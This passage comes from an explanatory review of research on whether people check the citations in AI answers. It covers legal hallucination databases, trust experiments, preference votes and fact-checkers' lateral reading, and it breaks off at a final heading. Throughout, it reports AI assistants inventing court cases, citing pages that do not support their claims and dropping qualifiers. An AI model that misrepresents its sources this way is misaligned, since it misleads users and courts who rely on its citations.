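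Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The people representing themselves are closer to ordinary users. They have a lot to lose, but some may not know where to look up a case or that an AI model can invent one. (Free Law Project, the US non-profit Hicks writes for, offers a free online tool for looking up a case by its citation.) Lawyers are trained to find and read cases, so they can't claim the same ignorance. Their failures show that expertise and the threat of punishment don't guarantee that people will do even the easiest of the four checks.

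Charlotin's database can't be used to calculate how often such failures happen. According to his description, which beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* reproduces, it does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings people prepared with AI and how many of those drafts contained an invented case. A lawyer who looks up a case, finds nothing and deletes it from the draft never appears in the database, which makes people look more careless than they are. The database also leaves out fakes that nobody in court noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about, which makes people look less careless than they are.

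For the same reason, the larger number of people representing themselves does not show that they check sources less than lawyers do. More of them may write their filings with AI, or judges may be more likely to catch their mistakes. Charlotin doesn't find the total alarming and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

The quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, users have fewer invented cases to miss, and the decline is weak evidence of whether they check more.

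Some of the decline may also disappear as he adds older cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 cases at the end of December 2025. Adding the 2026 figures brings this to about 2,100, which is about 230 fewer than the current total, so many cases probably entered the database late.

Looking up a case also catches only some errors. Charlotin lists one fabricated precedent and four misrepresented ones for a British immigration case from November 2025, and attributes the use of AI to a lawyer. Searching for the names would have exposed the fabricated case, but somebody had to read the judgments to find the other four errors.

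## How citations affect trust when nobody opens them

A citation can change what a user believes even if the user never opens it. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in March 2024 on 303 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants typed in ten questions of their own and got ChatGPT answers cut to three sentences. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that displayed a web address when the mouse hovered over them. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the addresses were taken at random from other participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon could carry a link about mortgages.

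Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimate that valid citations added 0.39 points. Answers with random citations were rated 0.27 points lower than those with valid ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than those with no citations.

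The evidence for that last gain is weak. Ding and colleagues write that even random citations raised trust. But they report a direct comparison with uncited answers only for the few random citations that people checked, and they found no significant difference there. They also treat 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. Some people rate everything generously, so the real uncertainty is larger than in the published figures.

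### Trust as not monitoring

Participants hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.77%. This is a lenient measure of checking, since it counts people who saw an address and never visited the page. Five citations attracted more attention than one: 59 of 101 people in the five-citation group checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the one-citation group. (Five numbers are also easier to brush with the mouse by accident.)

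Ding and colleagues explain their results with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't stand over the car during the repair. A citation gives the user a way to monitor the assistant, which may be reassuring even if the user never opens it. If this is right, unread citations should raise trust, and the users who check them should be those who trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues found both patterns in their data.

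The second pattern is the "significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations" that Ding and colleagues report in their abstract. It doesn't show that checking lowered trust, because participants decided for themselves when to check. An answer that looked odd could have made them suspicious, and the suspicion could have led both to the check and to the low rating. Baier's idea also predicts this. To measure the effect of checking itself, researchers would have to choose at random who checks.

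Another result suggests that the effect is small. Ding and colleagues compared trust ratings for the three questions before someone checked a citation with ratings for the three after. Trust did not fall significantly, even when the citation was random. Either people didn't notice that the address was unrelated to their question, or they noticed and trusted the next answers no less.

### A larger experiment with identical answers

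Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in March and April 2024 and registered their analysis plan in advance. Their 4,927 participants matched the US adult population fairly closely in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read answers from Google's AI Overviews to the same nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable links, and 814 saw the same text without them. (Other groups saw additions such as colours marking the AI's confidence.)

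Links had small effects, raising trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points, both on seven-point scales. Li and Aral tested these effects by shuffling the group labels at random 500 times. Differences this large appeared in 3.0% of the shuffles for trust and 4.4% for sharing, so the effects are probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the sample size might suggest.

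The links affected trust most among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology, and more among Democrats than Republicans. How often someone used AI made no significant difference. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes less educated and less tech-savvy people as more vulnerable to errors in AI search. That goes a little beyond the data, because the comparison between groups pools valid and invalid links. People without a degree also trusted AI answers less to begin with, so the links may partly have brought their trust up to everyone else's level.

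Li and Aral tested whether bad links work as well as good ones by replacing one link in each of seven answers. The new link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the links group saw three of the seven answers with the bad link and four with the original. Trust was 0.021 points lower with a bad link and willingness to share was 0.008 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The margin of error on trust includes a loss of about 0.05 points, half of what links had added.

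Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are "incorrect or hallucinated". But any other links in the answer stayed valid in their experiment, so it supports only the narrower claim that one bad link does little damage to trust.

The two answers the researchers left unaltered already contained errors. The one about government policy to fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", so an attentive reader would have noticed the problem from the title alone. Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which links significantly raised trust.

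### Do bad links cost trust?

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict. In Ding and colleagues' study, random citations raised trust only about a third as much as valid ones, while Li and Aral found almost no loss of trust from a broken link. Perhaps the bad citations were easier to notice in the first study, where every citation in the random group was off-topic for ten answers in a row and participants could see this by hovering over a citation. Li and Aral's participants met one bad link in an answer and had to click it to discover that it was broken.

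This explanation fits Li and Aral's result. They looked for signs that participants had noticed the bad links and found none. Participants spent about six seconds longer on pages with links, and they spent the most time on the first page. But a bad link on that page did not significantly affect their trust in the first answer or in the answers overall.

Ding and colleagues' figures don't fit well with the explanation that random citations lowered trust because participants noticed the mismatch. Participants could see the mismatch only by hovering over a citation, which they did for about one cited answer in ten. For those answers alone to lower average trust by 0.27 points, trust in them would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. But answers with random citations that participants checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. Participants who spotted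 a bad link might also have rated later answers lower, but Ding and colleagues looked for such a decline and did not find it.

Chance is a better explanation. The experiment compared 87 people with 110 others, all of whom asked different questions and so rated different answers. Li and Aral used the same answers for everyone and compared each person's ratings with and without a bad link, which removes both problems. Their study is better evidence, though it tested a milder fault. Neither experiment gives good reason to think that a bad link greatly reduces trust in an assistant among people who haven't looked at the link.

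### Votes for answers with more citations

Ratings in an experiment may differ from what people prefer when they want an answer for themselves. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on such preferences through a public website between March and May 2025. Visitors asked a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models with web search, and could vote for the better one. These visitors chose to compare AI models, and technology comparisons were their most common topic, so they probably knew more about AI than most people.

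The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of each competitor from the results of paired contests. They added the difference in the number of citations:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + β × citation lead of A))

Here β measures how strongly a citation lead, on a normalised scale, affects a model's chance of winning. Miroyan and colleagues estimate β at 0.209. If two models are equally strong, a one-unit lead in citations raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, and a one-unit lead in length raises it to about 58%.

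They then had an AI model compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Many of the irrelevant pages were loosely related to the claim, or the answer had drawn an inference that the page did not quite contain, so a voter would have had to read the page to notice the problem.

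Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Voters liked long answers, which contain more claims and therefore more citations of every kind, so their apparent preference for irrelevant citations may partly be a preference for length. Answers with many citations may also be more accurate or more thorough. The association with citation count was strongest for questions that called for analysis and not significant for requests for practical guidance, such as help with a computer fault. This may be because people can try out practical advice, so they rely less on citations to judge its quality.

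*SciArena* (2025) reports more than 20,000 votes on scientific answers from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training for the task. The number of citations hardly mattered (an effect of 0.039). Supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), and irrelevant or contradicting ones hurt it about as much (−0.154). Expertise probably explains some of this, since a specialist may recognise a cited paper and know its contents without opening it.

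A follow-up study, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026), casts further doubt on the idea that people simply like more citations. It reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and 169 from a similar dataset, ResearchQA, controlling for the length and content of the answers. Judges preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations went with a chance of winning that was 3.5 points lower in SciArena and 6.5 points lower in ResearchQA. Because the analysis holds the range of sources constant, the penalty probably falls on answers that cite the same few papers repeatedly.

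ResearchQA also provides evidence on citation faults that readers can see without opening a source. Some of its answers had numbered citations with no matching entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these faults lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. The sample is small, and the judges had doctoral-level training. Still, the result fits the view that people rate answers lower for bad citations when they can see the fault.

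The number of citations can sway people who evaluate scientific text, too. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that voters comparing AI-written literature reviews consistently favored the one with more citations, and calls this a visual bias. But a literature review is supposed to cover the literature, so voters may have good reason to reject one with few references.

Hou and colleagues did not reanalyse the Search Arena votes, which come closest to the behaviour of ordinary users. The preference for more citations in those votes might also shrink under the same controls.

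### Is it reasonable to trust an unread citation?

Trusting citations without opening them may be reasonable. People rely on unread references all the time, in encyclopedias and on medicine leaflets, and they would learn very little if they didn't. If answers with citations are usually more accurate than answers without them, it makes sense for users to trust them a little more. The experiments can't refute this, because the researchers deliberately removed any connection between citations and accuracy, and participants had no way of knowing that. Li and Aral showed the same text with and without links, while Ding and colleagues took an answer ChatGPT had already written and searched for pages that matched it.

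A citation often means that the model searched the web, and searching helps with factual questions. When Miroyan and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models on short factual questions, web search improved their accuracy considerably, to around 90%. Users therefore have some reason to prefer a searched answer to one from the model's memory, even if they don't open a link.

That comparison is becoming less useful, because most answers now have citations. Aral and colleagues found references in 92% of Google's AI answers in 2025, except on Covid, where the share was 50%. How much a citation tells the user depends on how much more often right answers have one than wrong answers do:

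odds of being right, given a citation = odds before × (share of right answers with citations ÷ share of wrong answers with citations)

Suppose 90% of answers are right, 92% have citations, and wrong answers are twice as likely as right ones to lack them. Seeing a citation then raises the chance that the answer is right from 90% to only 90.7%. An unopened citation would justify more trust than that only if citations were much rarer on wrong answers. An assistant that added a citation only after confirming that the page supported the claim would come closer to meeting that condition, but the error rates measured so far show that the leading assistants don't reliably check this.

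Trusting a citation without opening it is more reasonable when somebody else may check it. A reference in a scientific article deserves some trust even from readers who don't look it up, because reviewers and rivals may do so, and an author caught inventing sources faces consequences. But the user may be the only person who ever sees a particular AI answer. Developers do get feedback from votes like those in Search Arena, and Hou and colleagues describe such feedback as essential to how companies train and evaluate models. If voters reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, training on their votes does little to steer a model towards sources that support its claims.

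## Whether readers notice that a source does not support the claim

Opening a source helps only if the reader notices when it doesn't support the answer. The detection rate, the second factor in the catch rate, is the share of examined errors that readers recognise. An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, the Australian science agency, provides the data to calculate this rate for ordinary people reading simple texts.

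The researchers recruited 162 US adults through Prolific and asked each to judge 15 short AI answers about three articles from *The Conversation*, a website that presents research to the general public. The articles described efforts to save threatened animals, and the answers gave details such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had used an AI model to make these false answers plausible. One article reported that leaving food out for predators cut raids on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The false answer described a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. Another false answer placed the study in Canada instead of Scotland.

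Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect. One group of 54 could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the last group saw an explanation written by an AI model.

| What participants could read | Time per answer | Accuracy | Share of answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
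| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in accuracy are small enough that they could be due to chance. Judging only by accuracy and time, the AI explanation looks like a better choice than the full article, since it took little more than half as long.

### Calculating the detection rate

Accuracy mixes two things, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. To separate them, let r be the share of right answers that participants accepted and d the share of wrong answers that they accepted, so that the detection rate is 1 − d. Since 70% of the answers were right:

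accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − d)

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3d

Subtracting the second line from the first removes r:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.3(1 − 2d)

People detected about 74% of the wrong answers when they had the full article, 81% when they had the three passages, and about 40% when they had the AI explanation. These rates are calculated from accuracy and acceptance. For the full article, accuracy minus acceptance is 0.857 − 0.715 = 0.142. This difference equals 0.3(1 − 2d), where d is the share of wrong answers people accepted, so d is about 0.26.

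Irons and colleagues also plot accuracy on the wrong answers alone, and their statistical tests fit these figures. The group with AI explanations did far worse than the group with passages (by 1.78 standard deviations) and the group with full articles (by 1.18). The 30% share of wrong answers is an average, but a share of 28% or 32% would change the three detection rates by only about two percentage points.

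Substituting d into the equations shows that people with AI explanations accepted 98% of the right answers, compared with 91% for people with the full article. This raised their overall accuracy by about 5 points, which offset half of the roughly 10 points they lost by accepting more wrong answers. Overall accuracy therefore hides much of the difference between the groups. Someone who accepted every answer without reading would still have scored 70%.

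If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the ranking would have reversed. The AI-explanation group would have scored 92% and the full-article group 89%, even though the AI-explanation group missed most of the errors. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight, especially for an assistant that is usually right.

The passages did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who saw passages rejected more wrong answers than the full-article group did, but they also rejected more right ones (16% instead of 9%). Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when the passages didn't contain enough information to show whether it was right.

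The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer, but they instructed that AI to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong. Sometimes the AI argued against a wrong answer anyway. An AI that really checked the answers might have misled people less. Still, participants had little sense of how much they were missing, with average confidence at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in all three groups.

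Even with the full article, people missed about a quarter of the errors, although they knew their task was to find them, the articles were short and written for people like them, and many of the errors were obvious, such as Canada in place of Scotland. But they had no personal stake in subjects like capercaillies, and someone checking a fact about their own medicine might read more carefully.

### When opening the source is optional

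Irons and colleagues discarded responses from participants who had not looked at the evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) let participants decide whether to look. In August 2024 they gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI assistant. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Four of the answers had three links each. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when the answer was wrong.

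Participants opened at least one link for 25.0% of the wrong answers and 26.6% of the right ones, so they were no more likely to check the wrong answers. Most participants, 189 out of 308, never opened a link. Another 45 opened at least one for every answer, and they account for 57% of all the cases in which somebody opened a link.

When the assistant's answer was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Even after opening an accurate source, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Participants opened a source and rejected the answer for only about 9% of the wrong answers that had links.

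As in Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants chose when to click, so the difference between 37.0% and 24.2% reflects both the effect of opening a source and which answers people chose to check. The real benefit is smaller if people clicked mainly on answers they already doubted, and larger if they clicked when they could not judge the answer themselves. If the whole difference came from opening the source, doing so corrected about one in six of the errors that people would otherwise have accepted.

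Kim and colleagues did randomise whether an answer had links. Participants rejected 27.4% of the wrong answers with links and 19.5% of those without. This is better evidence that sources help, and it is encouraging because links also made participants more confident in their answers. But reading the sources may not explain the whole gain, since participants who didn't open the links still did slightly better than those who had none.

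The questions were also unusually hard. Kim and colleagues kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, which is worse than chance, so the wrong answer often seemed more natural. When Theta gave an answer with no links or explanation, people accepted 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. To correct an error, they had to reject their own hunch as well as the assistant's answer. People would probably do better on questions where their intuition didn't mislead them.

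People checked sources more often when a researcher was watching. In a smaller study in the same paper, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call, and they checked sources 63.8% of the time when ChatGPT provided them. One participant accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until they saw from the sources that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. Participants still agreed with a wrong answer in four of the 30 cases where they checked sources.

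### Why the results differ so much

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants from Prolific saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict of true or false. For each claim, they could click to open two documents with evidence in the same window. Most (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They still used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts and declined to use about a quarter of the correct ones.

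| Task and evidence | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Animal articles, full text | 91% | 26% |
| Animal articles, three passages | 84% | 19% |
| Animal articles, AI explanation | 98% | 60% |
| Fact-checking claims, two documents one click away | 73% | 36% |
| Hard yes-or-no questions, link opened | 82% | 63% |
| Hard yes-or-no questions, link not opened | 75% | 76% |

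People who did not open the links accepted wrong answers as readily as right ones, while those with the animal articles were good at telling the two apart.

Much of the difference comes from how easy it was to find the relevant fact. The animal articles were short and contained the correct answer to every question, so participants only had to judge whether the AI's answer matched. The links in Kim and colleagues' study led to ordinary web pages, and participants had to work out what was true. For the Brazil question, two of the three links under the correct answer led to pages about Brazil alone, so a reader who opened one still needed to find the population of the whole continent.

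The participants also had different expectations. Readers rarely have any expectation about where a capercaillie study took place, so they have little reason to doubt the article. In the fact-checking experiment, people could choose more research because they were unsure, without having found an error. The 64% of wrong verdicts that they declined to use is therefore an upper limit on the share they recognised as wrong.

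It seems realistic to expect about three quarters of people who read a short, plain page to notice when it clearly does not support the claim. Few citations in AI answers are that easy to check.

### When the claim is missing or only partly there

For every false answer in the animal experiment, the article gave the correct one. A reader checking the location would find Scotland and see that Canada was wrong. But in CiteTrace, the most common fault was that the cited page contained nothing to support the claim. A reader checking such a claim finds no contradiction and has to decide when to stop looking.

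In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five computer science students judged claims using sentences that an AI model had picked out as evidence. When they could read only a fixed selection, which was often incomplete, they left 23% of the claims undecided and got just 3% wrong. When they could keep reading down a ranked list of sentences, they left 5% undecided. These students noticed when the evidence was missing. But the sample was tiny and unusual, and the students had a "can't decide" button. A user at home who can't find a claim on the page may well go on believing it.

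Readers have even more trouble noticing when a page supports only part of a sentence. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) distinguishes between a citation that supports at least one claim in a sentence and a set of citations that supports every claim in it. One system in the study added information beyond its sources. Nearly all of its citations supported at least one claim, but far fewer of its sentences were fully supported than in the systems that stayed closer to their sources. A reader who opens a page that supports only part of a sentence will find the right topic and a matching fact, and may stop checking.

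Worledge and colleagues also timed 31 crowdworkers, screened for skill, as they checked whether sentences were fully supported by their citations. Checking took over 40% longer when the assistant paraphrased a source than when it quoted the source directly. When GPT-4 wrote the answer first and software found the sources afterwards, checking took up to three times as long as it did for quotations. Those sentences had about three citations each, which may explain some of the extra time.

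These figures measure how long people took and don't show how often they made mistakes. The answers from Claude Sonnet in CiteTrace averaged 12.7 citations that the researchers could score. If each took the 45.8 seconds that people needed with a full article, checking them all would take almost ten minutes. In practice it would probably take longer, because each citation may lead to a new page, while Irons and colleagues' participants judged five answers from a single article.

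### Dropped qualifiers and claims about causes

About 7% of the citations in CiteTrace left out an important qualifier. To notice this, the reader has to find the right sentence in the source and see that the difference in wording matters.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees to rate one-sentence research findings from psychology and medicine. Some findings were in a general form, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Others were in the past tense, which suggests a result from one group of patients, or contained "might" or "the study suggests". On a five-point scale for how widely a finding applies, psychologists rated the general form 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and medical researchers 0.48 points lower. When the wording changed to the past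 tense, both groups of experts also lowered their ratings more than laypeople did. People with advanced degrees in other fields did not clearly differ from laypeople in their ratings of the general form, so knowledge of the field, rather than education in general, probably helps.

Laypeople can notice such wording, however. Peters and colleagues also showed participants four ways of reporting the same result and asked which was best. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the unqualified statement; laypeople and experts had similar preferences. Readers may therefore notice a dropped qualifier if they compare the wording of the two sentences, as the experiment prompted participants to do. ChatGPT-5, given the same choice, picked the unqualified statement 52% of the time.

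Even careful readers may not notice that a source does not support a claim about causes. Suppose a study reports that people who take a certain drug have a higher risk of falls. The drug may cause falls, or frail people may be more likely to need the drug, so researchers write that the drug "is associated with" a higher risk. *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023) reports experiments with invented medical terms in which readers usually took such a sentence to mean that the first thing causes the second. Depending on the exact wording, they chose this reading 82% to 94% of the time when the only alternative was that the second thing causes the first. Participants still usually chose it when they could also answer that a third factor was responsible.

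If an assistant turns "associated with a higher risk" into "causes", many readers who open the study will think it supports the answer, because they will read the original wording as causal too. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* cites work by Adams and colleagues in which readers did not consistently distinguish between wordings such as "might", "linked to" and "associated with".

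### Long documents, several sources and paywalls

There is little direct evidence about ordinary people checking long documents, and what there is looks discouraging. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes spending almost £800 on crowdworkers to evaluate AI summaries and getting poor work. Only 24% passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had screened the workers, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing. The researchers concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with subjective judgement. These workers may have skimmed the text because crowdworkers earn more by working fast, but a user with one question about a forty-page report has a similar reason to skim.

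Claims that combine several pieces of information are hard to check even against a short text. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, participants were less accurate and less confident on answers that listed or summarised several points, such as the threats to an animal, than on simple facts, such as a location. The full article helped most with these longer answers, perhaps because short passages leave out part of what the reader needs, but the difference between the passages and the full article could be due to chance.

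When the evidence is spread over several research papers, even trained readers miss a lot. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, gave 15 graduate and medical students ten minutes to review the evidence for a single claim in an AI answer. Some of the cited papers only repeated a finding from another paper, so the students had to follow a second reference to reach the actual evidence. After using an ordinary tool for asking questions about papers, they correctly answered only 17.3% of questions about whether particular pieces of evidence had appeared in the sources. The score is somewhat unfair, because the researchers picked the evidence using their own competing tool and counted "I don't recall" as wrong. But nearly all the students had read more than twenty research papers, and ordinary users would probably find the task harder.

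Even a skilled reader cannot check a claim against text behind a paywall. The summary of a journal article is usually free, but it tends to contain the main result, which is the part an assistant is most likely to have right. In the corvane example, a reader without access would see the pain result but not the list of excluded patients.

Comparing an AI answer with the page it cites also won't reveal errors in the page itself. In research news, these errors often concern certainty. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) compared research papers with news stories and tweets about them. When the certainty of a finding changed, it most often went from somewhat certain to certain.

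## How fact-checkers, historians and students judge an unfamiliar source

A page can support an answer word for word and still be the work of a lobbying firm, so a user also needs to check the source. The best-known evidence on how people do this is older than AI assistants. For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017), two education researchers at Stanford University, compared 10 professional fact-checkers from well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations, 10 historians with doctorates and university or college posts, and 25 first-year Stanford undergraduates.

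Participants judged live websites on a laptop and said what they were thinking while the researchers recorded the screen. They could follow links, open new tabs and search the web, and the researchers repeatedly told them to do what they would normally do. Each session had six tasks and lasted about 45 minutes. Wineburg and McGrew report three of the tasks in detail.

### Bullying, the minimum wage and a lawsuit

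In the bullying task, participants had up to five minutes to judge each of two articles, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics and one from the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the largest professional organisation of paediatricians in the world, with 64,000 members and a leading journal. The College broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. It has an estimated 200 to 500 members, one full-time employee and no journal, and it campaigns against homosexuality. Its article advises schools not to design anti-bullying programmes around any particular group of pupils.

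The minimum-wage task began with an article on minimumwage.com, which warns that Danish-style wages would bring higher food prices and fewer jobs to the United States. The site's About page names its owner as the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a non-profit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute, but neither website mentions the firm. Participants had five minutes to evaluate the site. Those who had not reached the institute by then got a hint that somebody else paid for the site, and three more minutes to find out who.

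The lawsuit task concerned *Vergara v. California*, in which nine school pupils challenged teachers' job protections. Participants read a local television station's report, which didn't mention who was behind the case, then had five minutes to find out who had paid the pupils' legal bill of more than a million dollars. David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who founded the organisation Students Matter, had paid it.

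| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying: accuracy about the College (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Bullying: accuracy about the Academy (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Minimum wage: score before the hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Minimum wage: time to find the institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Minimum wage: share who traced the site to the PR firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
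| Minimum wage: time to reach the PR firm, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Lawsuit: time to find the funder | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Lawsuit: quality of sources (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable than the College. Half of the historians wouldn't commit to either, and 60% of the students preferred the College. Together, the 25 students earned 4 of a possible 50 points for their descriptions of the College. In the minimum-wage task, four out of five students spent none of their first five minutes looking into who ran the site.

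The fact-checkers' lead in the lawsuit task is weaker evidence than their lead in the other two tasks. The students were the fastest, and they scored lower mainly because Wineburg and McGrew gave points for finding Welch's name in a reputable source and confirming it elsewhere, which fact-checkers do habitually. One student found the name in 34 seconds on a partisan site created by a teachers' union and accepted it, and the name was correct. In the other two tasks, people who skipped the fact-checkers' usual checks ended up with false beliefs.

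### Lateral reading, step by step

Checker A, a fact-checker in the study, looked at the minimum-wage article for six seconds before opening the About page to see who ran the site. She opened the institute's website in a new tab, read its description of itself and said, "This is profoundly not helpful." Just over half a minute into the task, she searched Google for the institute's name.

Checker A skipped the first four results and chose SourceWatch, a reference site, which described the institute as one of several front groups created by a public relations firm. SourceWatch quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no evidence that it had an office. She followed the reference for that quotation to a National Public Radio story and searched the page for the institute's name instead of reading it all. She had her answer after a little over two minutes and went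 back to the original article, most of which she had not read.

The fact-checkers read laterally, which means they left an unfamiliar page to read about it in other sources. In the minimum-wage task, they left the article after 37 seconds on average and visited about six sites before reaching a conclusion. Most of the historians and students read vertically, judging the page from its own contents and appearance. One student spent two minutes playing with an interactive map of minimum wages, longer than he had spent on the article.

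Reading laterally also involves some patience with search results, which Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint. In the lawsuit task, Checker D spent nearly 20 seconds looking over the list before she clicked. The top three results all had ties to Students Matter, so she skipped them and opened three news reports and a Wikipedia article. She found Welch's name in Wikipedia and confirmed it in the *Washington Post*. The address and few lines of text in a search result are often enough to rule out a source with a stake in the question. The top result may be there because its owners know how to get a page ranked highly.

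The last step is to return to the original page and read it with the new information in mind. Checker C left the College's bullying article after eight seconds, looked up the organisation and came back after a minute and twenty seconds. He paused at a phrase in the summary about not singling out any group, which he recognised as a way of referring to gay pupils and pupils of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

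Investigating a site by leaving it takes some knowledge. One historian tried to find out who ran minimumwage.com. She typed the name into Google with a space in the middle and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding the word "conservative" didn't help, so she gave up and went back to reading the site. The fact-checkers knew to put a name in quotation marks, and they knew roughly where many publications stand politically. An ordinary user who has learned to leave the page may still get stuck as the historian did.

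### Why footnotes and logos misled the historians

Historians' work includes investigating who wrote a document, so their results surprised the researchers. The results were partly due to the historians' reliance on signs of credibility that work well in their own field. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references under the College's bullying article. One looked at the footnotes, thought they all seemed credible and said, "I can trust this site." Another said that the sources were all academic journals, but only six of the ten references were journal articles. The others were an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and an advocacy group.

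In academic publishing, a list of references is some evidence of quality. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* quotes Wineburg's later explanation that "overlapping safeguards" constrain scholarly citation and that unfamiliar websites have none of them. Anyone can put references to good journals under a bad article, and a bad AI answer can cite good sources too. Participants in experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral trusted answers a little more when they carried links, a similar inference from even less evidence.

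The College's site also looked the way people expect a medical organisation's site to look. It had an official-sounding name, a logo, a motto ("Best for Children"), a web address ending in .org and no flashing advertisements. The article had a doctor as its author and a summary like a research paper's. One student said that even the font and the logo made them think a group of experts had compiled it, and another took ".org" as a hint of government funding. Wineburg and McGrew compare this to the representativeness heuristic, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's term for judging how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member.

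The two misleading websites differed in how much vertical reading could reveal about them. The College stated its views openly in its mission statement and position papers, and Wineburg told Stanford News (*Stanford scholars observe 'experts'*) that it was "extremely easy to see" what the group stood for. A reader who explored more of the site could have worked it out. But nobody could have discovered Berman and Company by studying minimumwage.com, because the information was only available elsewhere.

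Wineburg and McGrew blame some of the students' mistakes on checklists from schools and libraries, including the CRAAP criteria that Ouyang and Narechania later used to score AI references. Readers using these lists check for details such as an author, a purpose, contact information or a date, most of which the owner of a dubious site can supply. The Employment Policies Institute, for example, had a .org address and was legally a charity. A checklist does no harm if readers look for the answers on other sites, but many will look on the page itself.

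### What a sample of 45 can show

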